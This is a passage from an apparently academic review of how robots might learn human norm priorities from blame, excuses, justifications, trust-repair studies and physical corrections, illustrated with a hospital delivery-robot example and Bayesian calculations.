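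What observers infer about a punished act and what they infer about the punisher depend on each other. If they know that the punisher cares about justice, they can conclude from the punishment that the act was probably wrong. If they know that the act was harmless, they may conclude that the punisher wanted to hurt the target. An observer who knows neither has one piece of evidence for two unknowns. For example, a robot in its first week on a hospital ward might see a manager take a nurse off the night rota for making noise. It couldn't tell from this alone whether the ward takes quiet seriously or the manager dislikes her. It could learn more by seeing how he treats other nurses for the same noise and how he treats her for other things.

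Wrongness is closer to a norm than anything participants inferred about the fishermen. But like an excuse, a punishment that shows an act to be wrong is evidence only that the norm exists. To learn which norm matters more, the observer would also have to know that the nurse faced a conflict between norms and that the punisher knew about it.

### What "because" implies

Listeners can also learn about norms from a causal explanation that contains no blame. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate remembers that she knows one subject well and the other badly, but not which. Later the flatmate hears Suzy cheering and asks what happened. Suzy replies, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!" Most people infer that anatomy was the subject she expected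 to fail.

Suzy needed to pass both exams, so both passes were causes of her success. When several causes are each necessary, people tend to name the abnormal one. To a listener who knows this, Suzy's remark about anatomy suggests that it was her weaker subject. If passing either exam had been enough, people would tend to name the normal cause, and the same remark would suggest that anatomy was her stronger subject.

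"Abnormal" can mean unusual, like Suzy's pass in anatomy, or against a rule. Kirfel and colleagues tested the second meaning with an animated story about Billy and Suzy, who share an office with a motion detector. Their boss tells one of them to come in at nine the next morning and the other to stay away. Both come in, and the alarm goes off. In one version it takes two people in the room to set off the alarm, and in the other one person is enough.

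Participants first saw the boss's instructions and chose whether the alarm had gone off "because Billy entered" or "because Suzy entered". They then saw a similar morning, but weren't shown the instructions. Ben, who knew the instructions, named Billy or Suzy as the cause, and participants had to infer whom the boss had told to stay away.

| What sets off the alarm | Participants who named the rule-breaker as the cause | Participants who inferred that Ben had named the rule-breaker |
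|---|---|---|
| Two people | 87% | 91% |
| One person | 37% | 41% |

The two columns are close, as Bayes' rule predicts. If both people are equally likely to have broken the rule before the speaker names anyone, and speakers name the rule-breaker 87% of the time, the person named has an 87% chance of being the rule-breaker. When one person is enough to set off the alarm, speakers are less consistent, so listeners can infer less.

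The first experiment had 154 participants after exclusions. About half of them saw colliding balls instead of the office workers, and the abnormal cause was a ball that usually failed to get past a barrier. The pattern was much the same, and Kirfel and colleagues found no effect of the type of norm on what listeners inferred. This limits what a learner can conclude from an explanation. Suppose a patient woke up because a noisy trolley passed and somebody had left her door open, and neither alone would have woken her. If a nurse says "she woke up because the door was open", a new robot can infer that open doors are abnormal at night and noisy trolleys perhaps are not. It can't tell from her remark whether the ward forbids open doors or people just usually close them.

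In a second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal but not whether both causes had been necessary or either was enough. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that both were necessary, they averaged 74 when the speaker named the abnormal cause and 27 when the speaker named the normal one. Kirfel and colleagues calculate from participants' own choices of explanation that Bayes' rule predicts 72.5 and 27.5. The first figure is correct, but the second should be about 16. Participants named the normal cause 13% of the time when both were necessary and 67% when either was enough, and 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) is about 0.16. Hearing the normal cause named made listeners less confident that both causes were necessary, but by less than Bayes' rule implies.

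How far participants' answers moved depended on how they themselves explained things. Eighty participants had named the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal one when either was enough. For them, hearing an abnormal cause instead of a normal one moved the average answer by 59 points. For the 44 who always named the abnormal cause, it moved the average by only 31 points. People seem to interpret an explanation by considering what they would have said. A robot has no such habits, so somebody would have to give it a model, based on measurements, of how speakers choose what to mention.

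### Why speakers name the cause they do

Harding and colleagues derive these habits from their model of a cooperative speaker. They suggest that when she doesn't know why the listener is asking, as is often the case, she imagines he wants to control similar events in future. They represent this as a game in which the listener picks one factor to change, and his score depends on how often changing it would change the outcome.

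In their example, a house with a thatched roof catches fire during a drought. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one roof in ten is thatched and eight summers in ten have a drought. The table gives the proportion of cases in which each change would make a difference.

| Factor the listener changes | Fire needs both thatch and drought | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The roof | 80% (whenever there is a drought) | 20% (whenever there is no drought) |
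| The drought | 10% (whenever the roof is thatched) | 90% (whenever the roof is not thatched) |

A helpful speaker should therefore name the rare factor (thatch) if the fire needed both factors, and the common factor (drought) if either was enough. A listener who expects this can infer which factor is rare or how the causes combine, as Kirfel and colleagues' participants did.

"Normal" in this derivation means frequent, so applying it to the office requires assuming that people usually obey their boss. Under that assumption, the permitted worker is nearly always in, and whether an alarm triggered by two people goes off depends mainly on whether the worker who should have stayed away comes in. This explains why speakers name the rule-breaker, but only because rule-breaking is rare. If everyone on a ward broke the quiet rule, noise would count as normal.

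Another of their examples comes closer to comparing norms. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before. Charlie is cross, and when he leaves the room, Bob asks Alice why. She says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was at least part of the cause. But if the birthday had mattered too, Alice would have mentioned it so that Bob could apologise for both. She didn't, so Bob can infer that lateness alone explains Charlie's mood.

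Bob now knows which of his two violations made Charlie cross. He still doesn't know which norm Charlie ranks higher, because he never had to choose between them. Charlie may care more about birthdays in general but have forgiven this violation.

The same account implies that speakers need not rank a reason highly to mention it often. In a version of the house fire, Bob lives nearby in a house with a thatched roof, so Alice tells him about the thatch and leaves out the drought, even though both were necessary for the fire. Similarly, a nurse might tell the technician who repairs trolleys about a squeaking wheel and tell the manager about the patient in bed nine. If a robot estimated priorities by counting the norms people mention, its estimates would depend partly on who asked.

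### Inferring priorities when the facts are known

No participant in these experiments has to infer which of two conflicting norms a speaker ranks higher. In most of the experiments, participants know the norms and infer the facts. They already agree that friends should help and that fishermen should aim for the largest catch. Kirfel and colleagues' participants infer whom a rule applied to that morning, but they know what kind of rule it was, and no second rule conflicts with it. Radkani and Saxe's observers infer how wrong a single act was. Davis and colleagues state that they did not examine the role of norms, and suggest testing whether people can infer from blame which norms and obligations hold.

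The robot in the corridor has the opposite problem, because it saw the trolley and the sleeping patients but doesn't know how the manager ranks quiet and medicine. Davis and colleagues point out that when a listener already knows what happened, blame can reveal the speaker's beliefs and desires. For example, some Americans blame school shootings on the gunman's mental health and others on the availability of guns, and a listener can infer what each of them wants to change. However, Davis and colleagues argue this point by example, and their experiments gave participants little information about the speaker.

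Their blame model could handle this problem if a weighted sum of norm violations replaced the largest catch. In the earlier choice between six minutes of noise and a two-minute delay, the manager might give quiet a weight of either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. β, which measures how reliably people choose the better option, is again 2. By the standards of a manager with a weight of 0.4, a sensible nurse takes the noisy trolley only 8% of the time, so he assigns her a blame of 0.92 for taking it. With a weight of 0.1, he assigns 0.08. The nurse's causal role is the same in both cases, so this calculation omits it. If the robot hears that he gave her low blame, and allows for as much scatter in such labels as Davis and colleagues found with the fishermen, it should assign a probability of 0.99 to his weight being 0.1.

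This near-certainty depends on the robot knowing that the manager thinks she chose the noise. If there is an even chance that he instead accepted an excuse, and would therefore give her low blame whatever his weights, the probability falls to 0.66. If the robot learns that he did accept an excuse, the probability returns to 0.5.

An experiment could test whether people make this distinction. It would need an invented community, because participants already have opinions about hospitals. Suppose workers at a remote seed station have two rules: close the seed store after using it, and answer the bell as soon as it rings. Sometimes the bell rings while a worker has the store open, and there is no time to do both.

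One group of participants would play the station's long-standing members. The experimenters would teach half of them that the store matters more than the bell, and the other half that the bell matters more. Each member would then read that a worker had answered the bell and left the store open, read the worker's explanation, and rate how much the worker was to blame. The members would give only a number, so that they could not state the ranking.

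A second group would play newcomers, who know both rules but not their order. They would see the incident, the explanation and the rating, and say which rule to keep when both can't be kept, how sure they are, and whether the worker left the store open on purpose. If they reason as the calculation suggests, their answers should follow this pattern:

| Worker's explanation | Blame rating | What newcomers should infer |
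|---|---|---|
| "The bell was ringing" | Low | The bell probably comes first |
| "The bell was ringing" | High | The store probably comes first |
| "I thought I had closed it" | Low | Little or nothing about the order |
| "I thought I had closed it" | High | The store matters, but little about the order |

The third row is the most important. Newcomers who conclude from it that the bell takes priority would be mistaking tolerance of an error for approval of a trade-off. Showing some newcomers only the ratings and others only the explanations would show how much each contributes to their conclusions.

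In a control version, a switch beside the bell would close the store, so the worker could have kept both rules. Newcomers should then learn nothing from a rating about which rule matters more. Experimenters could also ask newcomers what to do if the store would stay open all night instead of for a minute. Those who give the same answer in both cases would have learnt a fixed ranking, although the evidence supported only a comparison under particular circumstances.

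Because the experimenters would have assigned the rankings, they could mark each newcomer's answer about the order right or wrong. Davis and colleagues had no such standard, so they could not pay participants for accuracy. The design could also be extended to dishonest explanations by having participants play the workers and lose money when they receive high blame. Some of them would claim that a slip was a choice, and the experimenters could measure how often, whereas the rate in the ward example was invented.

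## Experiments with robots that justify or excuse a violation

A robot on a ward will sometimes have to break a rule itself. It may wake a patient while bringing urgent medicine, and the ward manager will want to know why. His reaction to its answer is further evidence of how he ranks the two norms. Researchers have mostly studied such reactions to find out how a robot can regain people's trust after letting them down. Their results matter to a norm learner because they show that trust and blame depend on much besides how people rank norms.

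### Blaming the act and trusting the robot

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, a 2025 preprint, compares two responses a robot can give after resolving a norm conflict, a justification and a mere explanation of why it acted. On the ward, "I was making the two o'clock delivery" would be a mere explanation, and "bed nine's health mattered more than a quiet corridor" would be a justification. Across three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did, even among observers who disagreed with what the robot had done.

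*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result by Malle and Phillips (2023). Robots that appealed to a normative principle after a moral dilemma kept people's trust and received less blame, while robots that gave a correct causal account did not.

The preprint concludes that people blame the robot for the particular violation but also credit it with being able to make trustworthy decisions in general. A learner that took restored trust in the robot for agreement with its decision would therefore be mistaken. Even if the manager thinks the medicine could have waited, he may still trust a robot that noticed the sleeping patients, weighed them against bed nine and could say so, because such a robot will probably decide sensibly on other nights.

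The robot learns little about whether a person shares its ranking of the norms when a justification restores his trust. Suppose, for illustration, that a justification restores trust with probability 0.8 if he shares the ranking and 0.6 if he doesn't. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that he shares it, seeing his trust return should raise this only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57.

A drop in blame is also weak evidence of agreement, because justifications soften disapproval even among people who disagree. The blame that remains is more informative. Suppose the manager stays annoyed with probability 0.2 if he agrees and 0.7 if he disagrees, and that his annoyance is otherwise unrelated to his trust. If he trusts the robot again but is still annoyed, its belief that he agrees should fall to about 0.28. A robot that recorded only his trust would have raised that belief instead. The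 robot could also ask him what it should have done.

Trust and blame can vary separately even when the agent offers no justification. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) found this with a version of the trolley problem. A repairman in a coal mine sees a train without brakes heading for a wall with four miners aboard. He can switch it to a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a single miner working there. Participants read either that he switched the train or that he left it alone. They rated his blame on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible". They also rated how much they would trust him, how comfortable they would be relying on him in a dangerous task, how intelligent he was and how well his co-workers liked him.

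In the first experiment, participants blamed the agent more for switching the train (47.9 on average) than for not switching it (27.8). Yet they found the agent more intelligent and trustworthy if he had switched it. A learner that used blame would infer that these people rank the ban on killing above the duty to save lives, while one that used trust would infer the opposite.

Even a question about norms can fail to show how people rank them. A participant in Kasenberg and colleagues' study could sincerely say she trusted the shopping robot to obey norms in a principled way and still put its rules in a different order.

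### An explosion on the quickest route

A norm learner may get more information by asking about different aspects of trust separately. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) measured three: ability (competence at the task), integrity (adherence to acceptable principles) and benevolence (whether the partner's motives and priorities seem to match one's own). Benevolence is therefore the closest to what a norm learner needs to infer.

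Their 44 participants, all students, played military scouts in a computer game. Their orders were to inspect an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A partner with a sensor for explosives led the way. For half of the participants this was a human soldier and for the other half a four-legged robot, and an experimenter in the next room controlled both. On each of two missions, the partner first steered the participant safely past one explosive. Some time later, another went off a few metres ahead, startling but harmless. The partner then gave one of two explanations, and each participant heard a different one on each mission:

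- Error: "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive."
- Choice: "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving."

In both versions, the partner acknowledged having put the participant in danger. In the first, the partner also admitted to having given bad advice. The first version is an excuse, and the second is a justification. Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission.

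| Explanation | Aspect of trust | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The benevolence ratings fell after the explosion, before anyone had said what went wrong. The excuse then restored them to their original level, while the justification lowered them further. People would respond this way if they had been unsure whether the partner had made a mistake or taken a risk. A robot that tracked such ratings could use them to check whether somebody had understood its violation as a choice.

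The further fall after the justification is also weak evidence that participants would not have put speed above their own safety. It is weak because one of the statements they rated was that the partner would act in their best interest. A scout could think the mission comes first and still disagree with that statement after her partner led her towards a bomb. Kox and colleagues did not ask participants which route they would have taken.

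The preprint found that justifications restored trust, but it compared them with bare explanations, whereas Kox and colleagues compared a justification with an excuse. Both results can be true if an excuse restores more trust than a justification, and a justification more than a bare explanation. The participants in the game were also the people the partner had endangered, and they may have thought saving time was a poor reason.

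Kox and colleagues had no condition in which the partner said nothing, so some of the recovery in ability may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, a related study from Utrecht University, compares five responses: silence, apology, denial, explanation and compensation.

If excuses restore more trust, anyone who has made a deliberate trade-off has a motive to call it a mistake. In the ward example in numbers, a nurse who chose the noise gave an excuse with a probability of only 0.05. If that probability were 0.3, with a matching fall in her justifications and the other numbers unchanged, an excuse would lower the robot's belief that medicine outranks quiet from 0.82 to 0.69, rather than to 0.44. The excuse would therefore remove much less of the evidence that the noise had provided.

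Kox and colleagues expected the excuse to leave ability ratings low, because it involves admitting a technical failure, but the ratings rose. They suggest that the partner's admission that it had given bad advice may have worked as an apology, and that some participants may have blamed the sensor rather than the partner. One wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." People who think this way could forgive a ward robot for failing to hear its own wheels but still hold it fully responsible for its route.

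### Retaliation over a broken promise

Giving a rating requires no sacrifice from participants. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) instead observed whether people would give up points to take revenge on a robot. Its 82 participants played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against Echo, a small humanoid robot, scoring points by hitting asteroids. They occasionally received a power-up and could use it either to blast every asteroid on the screen, for about 90 points on average, or to immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds, for about 58.

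Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant. During the round it did so anyway. It then exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" Sebo and colleagues call the first a competence violation and the second an integrity violation. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button. Participants received a power-up of their own in the next round, and this is how many used it to immobilise Echo:

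| What Echo exclaimed | Echo apologised | Echo denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button!" | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| "You're immobilized!" | 30.0% | 60.0% |

Overall, 45.0% of participants retaliated after the apparently deliberate violation and 21.4% after the apparent mistake. For an observer who hadn't heard Echo's exclamation and thought both versions equally likely, seeing a participant retaliate would raise the probability that Echo had seemed to act on purpose from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.214), or about 0.68. The observer would have to watch the first reaction, because the difference between the two versions had disappeared by the participants' second power-up.

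Sebo and colleagues also asked about trust after the game, on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 3.54 among participants who heard about the wrong button and then got an apology, 2.88 among those who got an apology after the gloating, and 2.73 among those who got a denial after the wrong button. The group that retaliated most did not differ significantly in trust from any of the others. Sebo and colleagues suggest that retaliation was a more immediate response and the questionnaire a more considered one, so a learner's conclusion may depend on when it observes people's reactions.

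Crossing competence with integrity comes close to separating errors from choices, but the deliberate version involves no trade-off between norms, because Echo breaks its promise so that it can win and names no norm that it upheld. Echo is like the nurse who takes the noisy trolley because it is nearer. People's anger at either one shows only that they expect the rule to be followed even when breaking it is convenient. The broken promise could show something about priorities only if Echo had also had a competing obligation, such as an earlier promise to the experimenter to test the immobiliser.

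Some participants faced something like a norm conflict. Twenty agreed afterwards that they had promised Echo not to immobilise it, and several had said so aloud during the game. Echo's broken promise gave them a reason to retaliate, but doing so would have meant breaking their own. Ninety per cent of them never immobilised Echo, compared with 51.6% of the other participants. They may have ranked keeping a promise above getting even. But Sebo and colleagues think they may simply have been trusting people, and they also trusted Echo more than the others did. Immobilising Echo was also the worse move for points, so some may have felt no conflict.

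In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) tested apology, denial and compensation as responses to a robot's integrity and competence violations in a laboratory study. Integrity violations damaged moral trust more, while competence violations affected trust in the robot's performance. The kind of trust that falls is therefore a clue to whether a person saw the violation as a choice or an error. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, after either kind of violation.

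Participants who were generally trusting were also more receptive to apologies. If one nurse forgives a robot for making noise while delivering medicine and another doesn't, they may agree on whether quiet or medicine matters more and differ only in how readily they trust. To tell, the robot would need to know how each nurse usually reacts.

A learner also cannot assume that a given response always has the same effect. Sebo and colleagues describe an experiment with human job applicants in which P. H. Kim and colleagues (2004) found that people trusted an accountant more if he apologised for a mistake than if he denied it, but trusted him more if he denied a deliberate wrong than if he apologised for it. Sebo and colleagues found a pattern in the same direction for Echo, but the advantage of denial after the deliberate violation was not statistically significant. *A theoretical model to explain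 mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) reports that a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert found no consistent effects across studies of trust repair with robots.

### Refusing a command

A robot that refuses an order breaks a norm, since people generally expect it to do as they ask. If it says the act would be wrong, it justifies the refusal by naming a norm that it ranks above obedience. If it says it can't carry out the order, it gives an excuse. Hanson and colleagues studied orders for which both answers are true.

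Ninety-seven people watched videos of a small robot standing between two actors, one of whom, Gabby, was asleep. The other told the robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto her. Participants knew that pushing was somewhat challenging for this robot and throwing nearly impossible. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Each participant watched three such requests and chose the best of four refusals for each.

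| Refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Cites the norm only | 132 |
| Cites the norm and the incapacity | 126 |
| Gives no reason | 20 |
| Cites the incapacity only | 13 |

People wanted the robot to mention the norm in 258 of 291 choices. How bad or how hard the request was made little difference. One participant objected that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". Others liked hearing about that ability because they wanted to know what the robot could do, or thought mentioning it would discourage further requests.

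Hanson and colleagues point out that a robot that mentions only its weak arms may seem willing to pour the coffee if it had better ones, while a robot that mentions only the norm may seem able to pour it. Listeners who reason this way would learn about the robot's priorities from the reason it leaves out, but the experiment measured only which refusal participants preferred, not what they inferred from it.

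A learner could use the same reasoning on people. Suppose a patient asks a nurse to turn on the television at 2 a.m., and she replies that the remote is broken. If people usually mention a norm when one applies, her silence about the sleeping patients suggests she doesn't object to the noise. But Hanson and colleagues' participants were choosing words for a robot, and a nurse may blame the remote to avoid lecturing somebody who can't sleep.

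A learner can conclude less from the longer answer, because in Horty's reason model a reason that combines more considerations supports a weaker conclusion. "I won't, because it would hurt her" shows that the ban on hurting people outranks obedience. "I won't, because it would hurt her and I would probably miss" shows only that the two considerations together outweighed obedience. Participants chose the two kinds of answer about equally often, so a learner would often get only the weaker conclusion.

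### Reasons that sound wrong from a robot

A reason can also fail because of who gives it. In Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, 292 Americans imagined a person or a robot approaching them with a box of cookies. The stranger had been eating with friends, had some cookies left over and offered them one. In half of the stories, the stranger also offered to pay them two dollars to eat it.

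On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the plausibility of the story about eating with friends at 5.45 when a person told it and 2.75 when a robot did. The less plausible they found it, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the speaker and the less likely they were to take the cookie. The link between implausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot.

The offer was generous rather than harmful, though Lebrun and colleagues note that paying somebody to eat your cookie goes against the ordinary expectation that people look after their own interests. They also measured the plausibility of the robot's explanation without varying it independently. A participant who was wary of the robot from the start might have rated its explanation implausible for that reason, so the study can't show that a better explanation would have persuaded her. They recommend testing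 this by giving the same robot a plausible and an implausible explanation.

If the effect is real, a robot can't simply reuse the justifications and excuses that work for the people around it. "I was exhausted" is an ordinary excuse from a nurse at the end of a double shift, but it would sound absurd from a robot and might make the manager suspicious of the delivery itself. If he then stayed annoyed, he would be reacting to the excuse, and the robot should not count his annoyance as evidence that he cares a great deal about quiet.

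### Whether blame of robots reveals human priorities

These are all reactions to robots, or to characters playing robots, and a learner might try to apply them to people as well. If the manager blames the robot for waiting with the urgent medicine, he might not want a nurse to wait either. That inference would be safe if people held robots and humans to the same priorities.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) found signs that people apply different moral norms to robots and humans. In two online experiments with 316 participants, people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought it permissible for a human to make the sacrifice, but blamed a human who made it more than one who did nothing.

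Malle and Scheutz repeated the comparison in 2016 using the coal mine scenario. In the first of three experiments, 633 participants saw a picture of the repairman, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. The second had 941 participants and the third 423. In the third, the agent could save the four miners by dropping a heavy cart onto the track, and some versions had no pictures. The table gives average blame for sacrificing one miner minus average blame for letting four die.

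| Experiment | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral wording, mechanical robot | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2, mechanical robot | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3, no picture | +30.7 | 0 |
| 3, mechanical robot | +17.7 | −5.1 |

A positive number means that people blamed the agent more for acting than for standing back, and a negative number means the opposite. In the first experiment, and in the picture version of the third, the choice that drew more blame was different for the robot than for the repairman. A robot therefore couldn't correct for the difference by adding a constant to every rating, as it could if people were merely more lenient towards machines. If it learned from how people blamed the repairman, it would conclude that it should leave the train alone, but if it learned from the blame it received, it would conclude that it should probably switch the train.

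In the first experiment, people on average blamed the human (27.8) and the mechanical robot (31.4) to a similar degree for letting the four miners die. They blamed the human much more (47.9) than the robot (24.0) for making the sacrifice. The third experiment has the same pattern. From these averages, people seem to allow a robot to make the sacrifice more readily than they demand it, which is a more specific and slightly different conclusion from the one in 2015.

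The evidence for the reversal is not strong. Malle and Scheutz describe the second experiment as a failure to replicate. In the first experiment, the difference between human and robot disappeared when the story's wording was that the agent would direct the train "toward the single miner" instead of onto a side rail. In the third, the p-value for the difference was 0.08 with pictures and 0.031 without them, but the 0.031 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.06.

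The robot's appearance also mattered. People blamed the humanoid robot and the AI system much as they blamed the human, but they blamed the other robot differently, even though the text described both robots identically. In the first experiment, however, the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). If the effect holds up, giving a hospital delivery robot a face would change the blame it learns from.

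Many participants also rejected artificial agents as targets of blame in their written comments (35.5% in the first experiment, 32.5% in the second and 23% in the third). Such people often set the slider to zero, so a robot that interpreted a zero as approval would mistake them for supporters of whatever it had done. Malle and Scheutz identified these people by asking all participants to explain their ratings, and a robot could do the same.

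Both the refusal to blame machines and the blame itself may vary between societies. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) uses moral dilemmas to study cultural differences and people's rejection of robots as targets of blame. A robot that learned to correct for such refusals in one country's hospitals would need to check the correction before using it in another's.

The wording of a story can also change the results. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports that when the story described a robot as having mental states, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They judged bad consequences more intentional than good ones when a human caused them, but not when the robot did. When the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about responsibility, the pattern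 reversed for both agents, and people saw good consequences as more intentional and gave more praise for them. The manager may therefore judge the robot differently if he is told that it "decided to ignore" the sleeping patients than if he is told that it drove past them.

The difference in blame has two possible explanations, with different consequences for a learner. People may have separate norms for robots, as the subtitle of the 2015 paper proposes. A robot could then learn from blame how people want robots to behave, which it needs to know for its own deliveries, but not how they rank the same norms for a nurse. Alternatively, people may apply the same norms but assume different facts. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical robot brings to mind an agent that is more rational and less prone to guilt or worry about its reputation. An observer might then suppose that the robot had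 calculated the outcome carefully and the repairman had panicked. In the path model of blame, this would change the observer's judgments about the agent's reasons and ability, but not how the observer ranks the norms.

Letting both agents speak would help to decide between the two accounts. If the repairman and the robot each explained that they had checked the track, were certain of the outcome and acted to save four lives, observers would be less likely to imagine different reasons for each. Any remaining difference in blame would suggest separate norms. Kox and colleagues' game provides a hint, because the human and the robot gave the same explanations and trust changed in the same way for both. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, partly because Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines by their results. But the game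 had only 22 participants per partner and showed both partners as animated figures, so it could easily have missed a difference.

Until somebody settles this, a ward robot should record whether each blame rating was aimed at a person or a machine, and estimate weights separately for the two. To compare them, it can ask the manager about the same delivery twice, once as if the robot had made it and once as if a nurse had. If he would have forgiven the nurse for waiting until morning but not the robot, the robot should use his complaint to decide what to do on its own next round, but not to estimate what he wants from the nurse.

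## Systems that learn from language together with corrections

A nurse who dislikes what a delivery robot is doing can push it somewhere else instead of rating it, and she will often say something while doing it. The push shows the robot that she prefers the new path to the one it had planned. Her words may explain why, and may also show whether the push had anything to do with the robot's priorities.

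Engineers long treated a person's push on a robot as a disturbance. For safety, the robot gave way while somebody held it, then returned to its plan. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the robot should instead treat a push as evidence that its reward function is wrong, and change the function before finishing the task. Later systems that learn from corrections mostly build on this method or depart from it.

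### How a push changes the weights

The robot plans the path that scores best under its current weights. When somebody pushes it, it estimates the path the person wants by spreading the push smoothly over the rest of the plan. It then adds up each feature, such as speed or distance from a person, along both paths, and changes every weight by the rule

new weight = old weight + α × (total on the corrected path − total on the planned path)

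The smaller the step size α, the more slowly the robot moves away from its initial weights. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that people push roughly in line with what they want. Jeon and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat feedback as a choice.

Here is an invented case. A robot is carrying medicine down the main corridor at 2 a.m. when a nurse pushes it into a side passage. The passage leads away from the bedrooms, so patients hear three fewer minutes of noise, but the medicine arrives two minutes later. The robot loses one point of reward for each minute of noise and one for each minute of delay, so both weights are −1. With α at 0.1, they become:

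- noise: −1 + 0.1 × (−3) = −1.3
- delay: −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8

With penalties written as positive numbers, the norm weight for quiet has risen from 1 to 1.3 and the weight for promptness has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

The push alone does not require this change. If the nurse knew both consequences and chose well, three minutes of noise must be worse than two minutes of delay, so quiet must weigh at least two-thirds as much as promptness. The original weights satisfied that condition. Under those weights, taking the passage unaided would have scored one point higher, so the robot's priorities were compatible with the nurse's and something else went wrong. Its planner may have overlooked the passage, or the robot may have planned the turn but missed it. The derivation does not cover such cases, because it assumes the planned path is about the best available under the current weights.

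Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup badly. The arm tilted the cup in one task, held it too high above a table in another, and moved it over a laptop in a third. Participants used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the right one when the robot learned from their pushes than when it gave way and then resumed its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't. They found it about equally predictable in both cases.

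The researchers chose the right path and showed it to participants beforehand, so participants did not have to decide what mattered. The robot considered only its speed and the one feature it was getting wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the rule can recover a known objective from deliberate pushes, but it did not test a conflict between norms. The method also cannot label a push as a mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that, with more features, the robot would have to work out which of them the person was trying to correct.

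### What three remarks should change

Suppose the nurse says one of three things as she pushes the robot into the passage. The table gives the weights each remark would support if the robot believes her.

| Remark | Weights it supports changing | Noise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People are asleep" | Noise | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| "Quiet matters more than speed here" | Noise and delay | −1.3 | −0.8 |
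| "You missed the turning" | Neither | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the nurse says "People are asleep," she gives a reason to avoid noise but doesn't mention speed. She may have accepted the delay, or she may not know that the passage is slower. A cautious robot could therefore update only its weight on noise. If she says "Quiet matters more than speed here," she shows that she considered both and accepted the delay, so the robot has grounds to update both weights. In this report's terms, she is justifying the correction as a deliberate trade-off. If she says "You missed the turning," she is pointing out an error, so the robot should check its navigation and leave its weights unchanged.

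Many systems use words only to select the features that a correction is about. If such a system selects the feature the nurse wanted to change, it will pick noise for both of the first two remarks and end with weights of −1.3 and −1.0 each time, so the difference between the remarks disappears. If it selects every feature she mentions, it will also pick delay for the second remark, and the weights will differ. But "Speed matters more than quiet here" would produce the same weights as the second remark because it mentions the same two features, although it means the opposite. Either way, the system loses the ranking that the second remark adds to the first.

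In this example the loss does little harm, because the push happens to move the weights in the direction of the ranking. The loss matters more if the robot starts with a weight of −3 for delay. The passage then gains three points for reduced noise and loses six for delay, so the robot stays in the corridor. After one push the weights are −1.3 for noise and −2.8 for delay. After the same push on three nights they are −1.9 and −2.4, the passage scores better than the corridor, and the robot starts taking it unprompted. The nurse then has no further reason to push. She has said three times that quiet matters more than speed, but the robot still gives a minute of delay more weight than a minute of noise. On another night, it would refuse a detour that adds one minute and spares the patients one minute of noise, even though she would want it to take that detour.

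A robot could also choose which feature to update without any words. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports that Bajcsy and colleagues showed in 2018 that updating only the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning. On the ward, the noise level changed most, so the robot would learn the weights that "People are asleep" supports. It would learn the same weights even if the nurse had deliberately given up speed for quiet.

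The nurse might also stumble against the robot and push it into the passage by accident. If she says so, the robot should discard the correction. If it only suspects an accident, it could scale the update by the probability that she meant the push. At 70%, the weights would move to −1.21 and −0.86. A remark that marks an error would then reduce the size of the update, whereas a remark about noise would change which weights the update affects. A system that handles all three remarks needs both adjustments and a way to use a ranking.

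### Comments as praise or criticism of features

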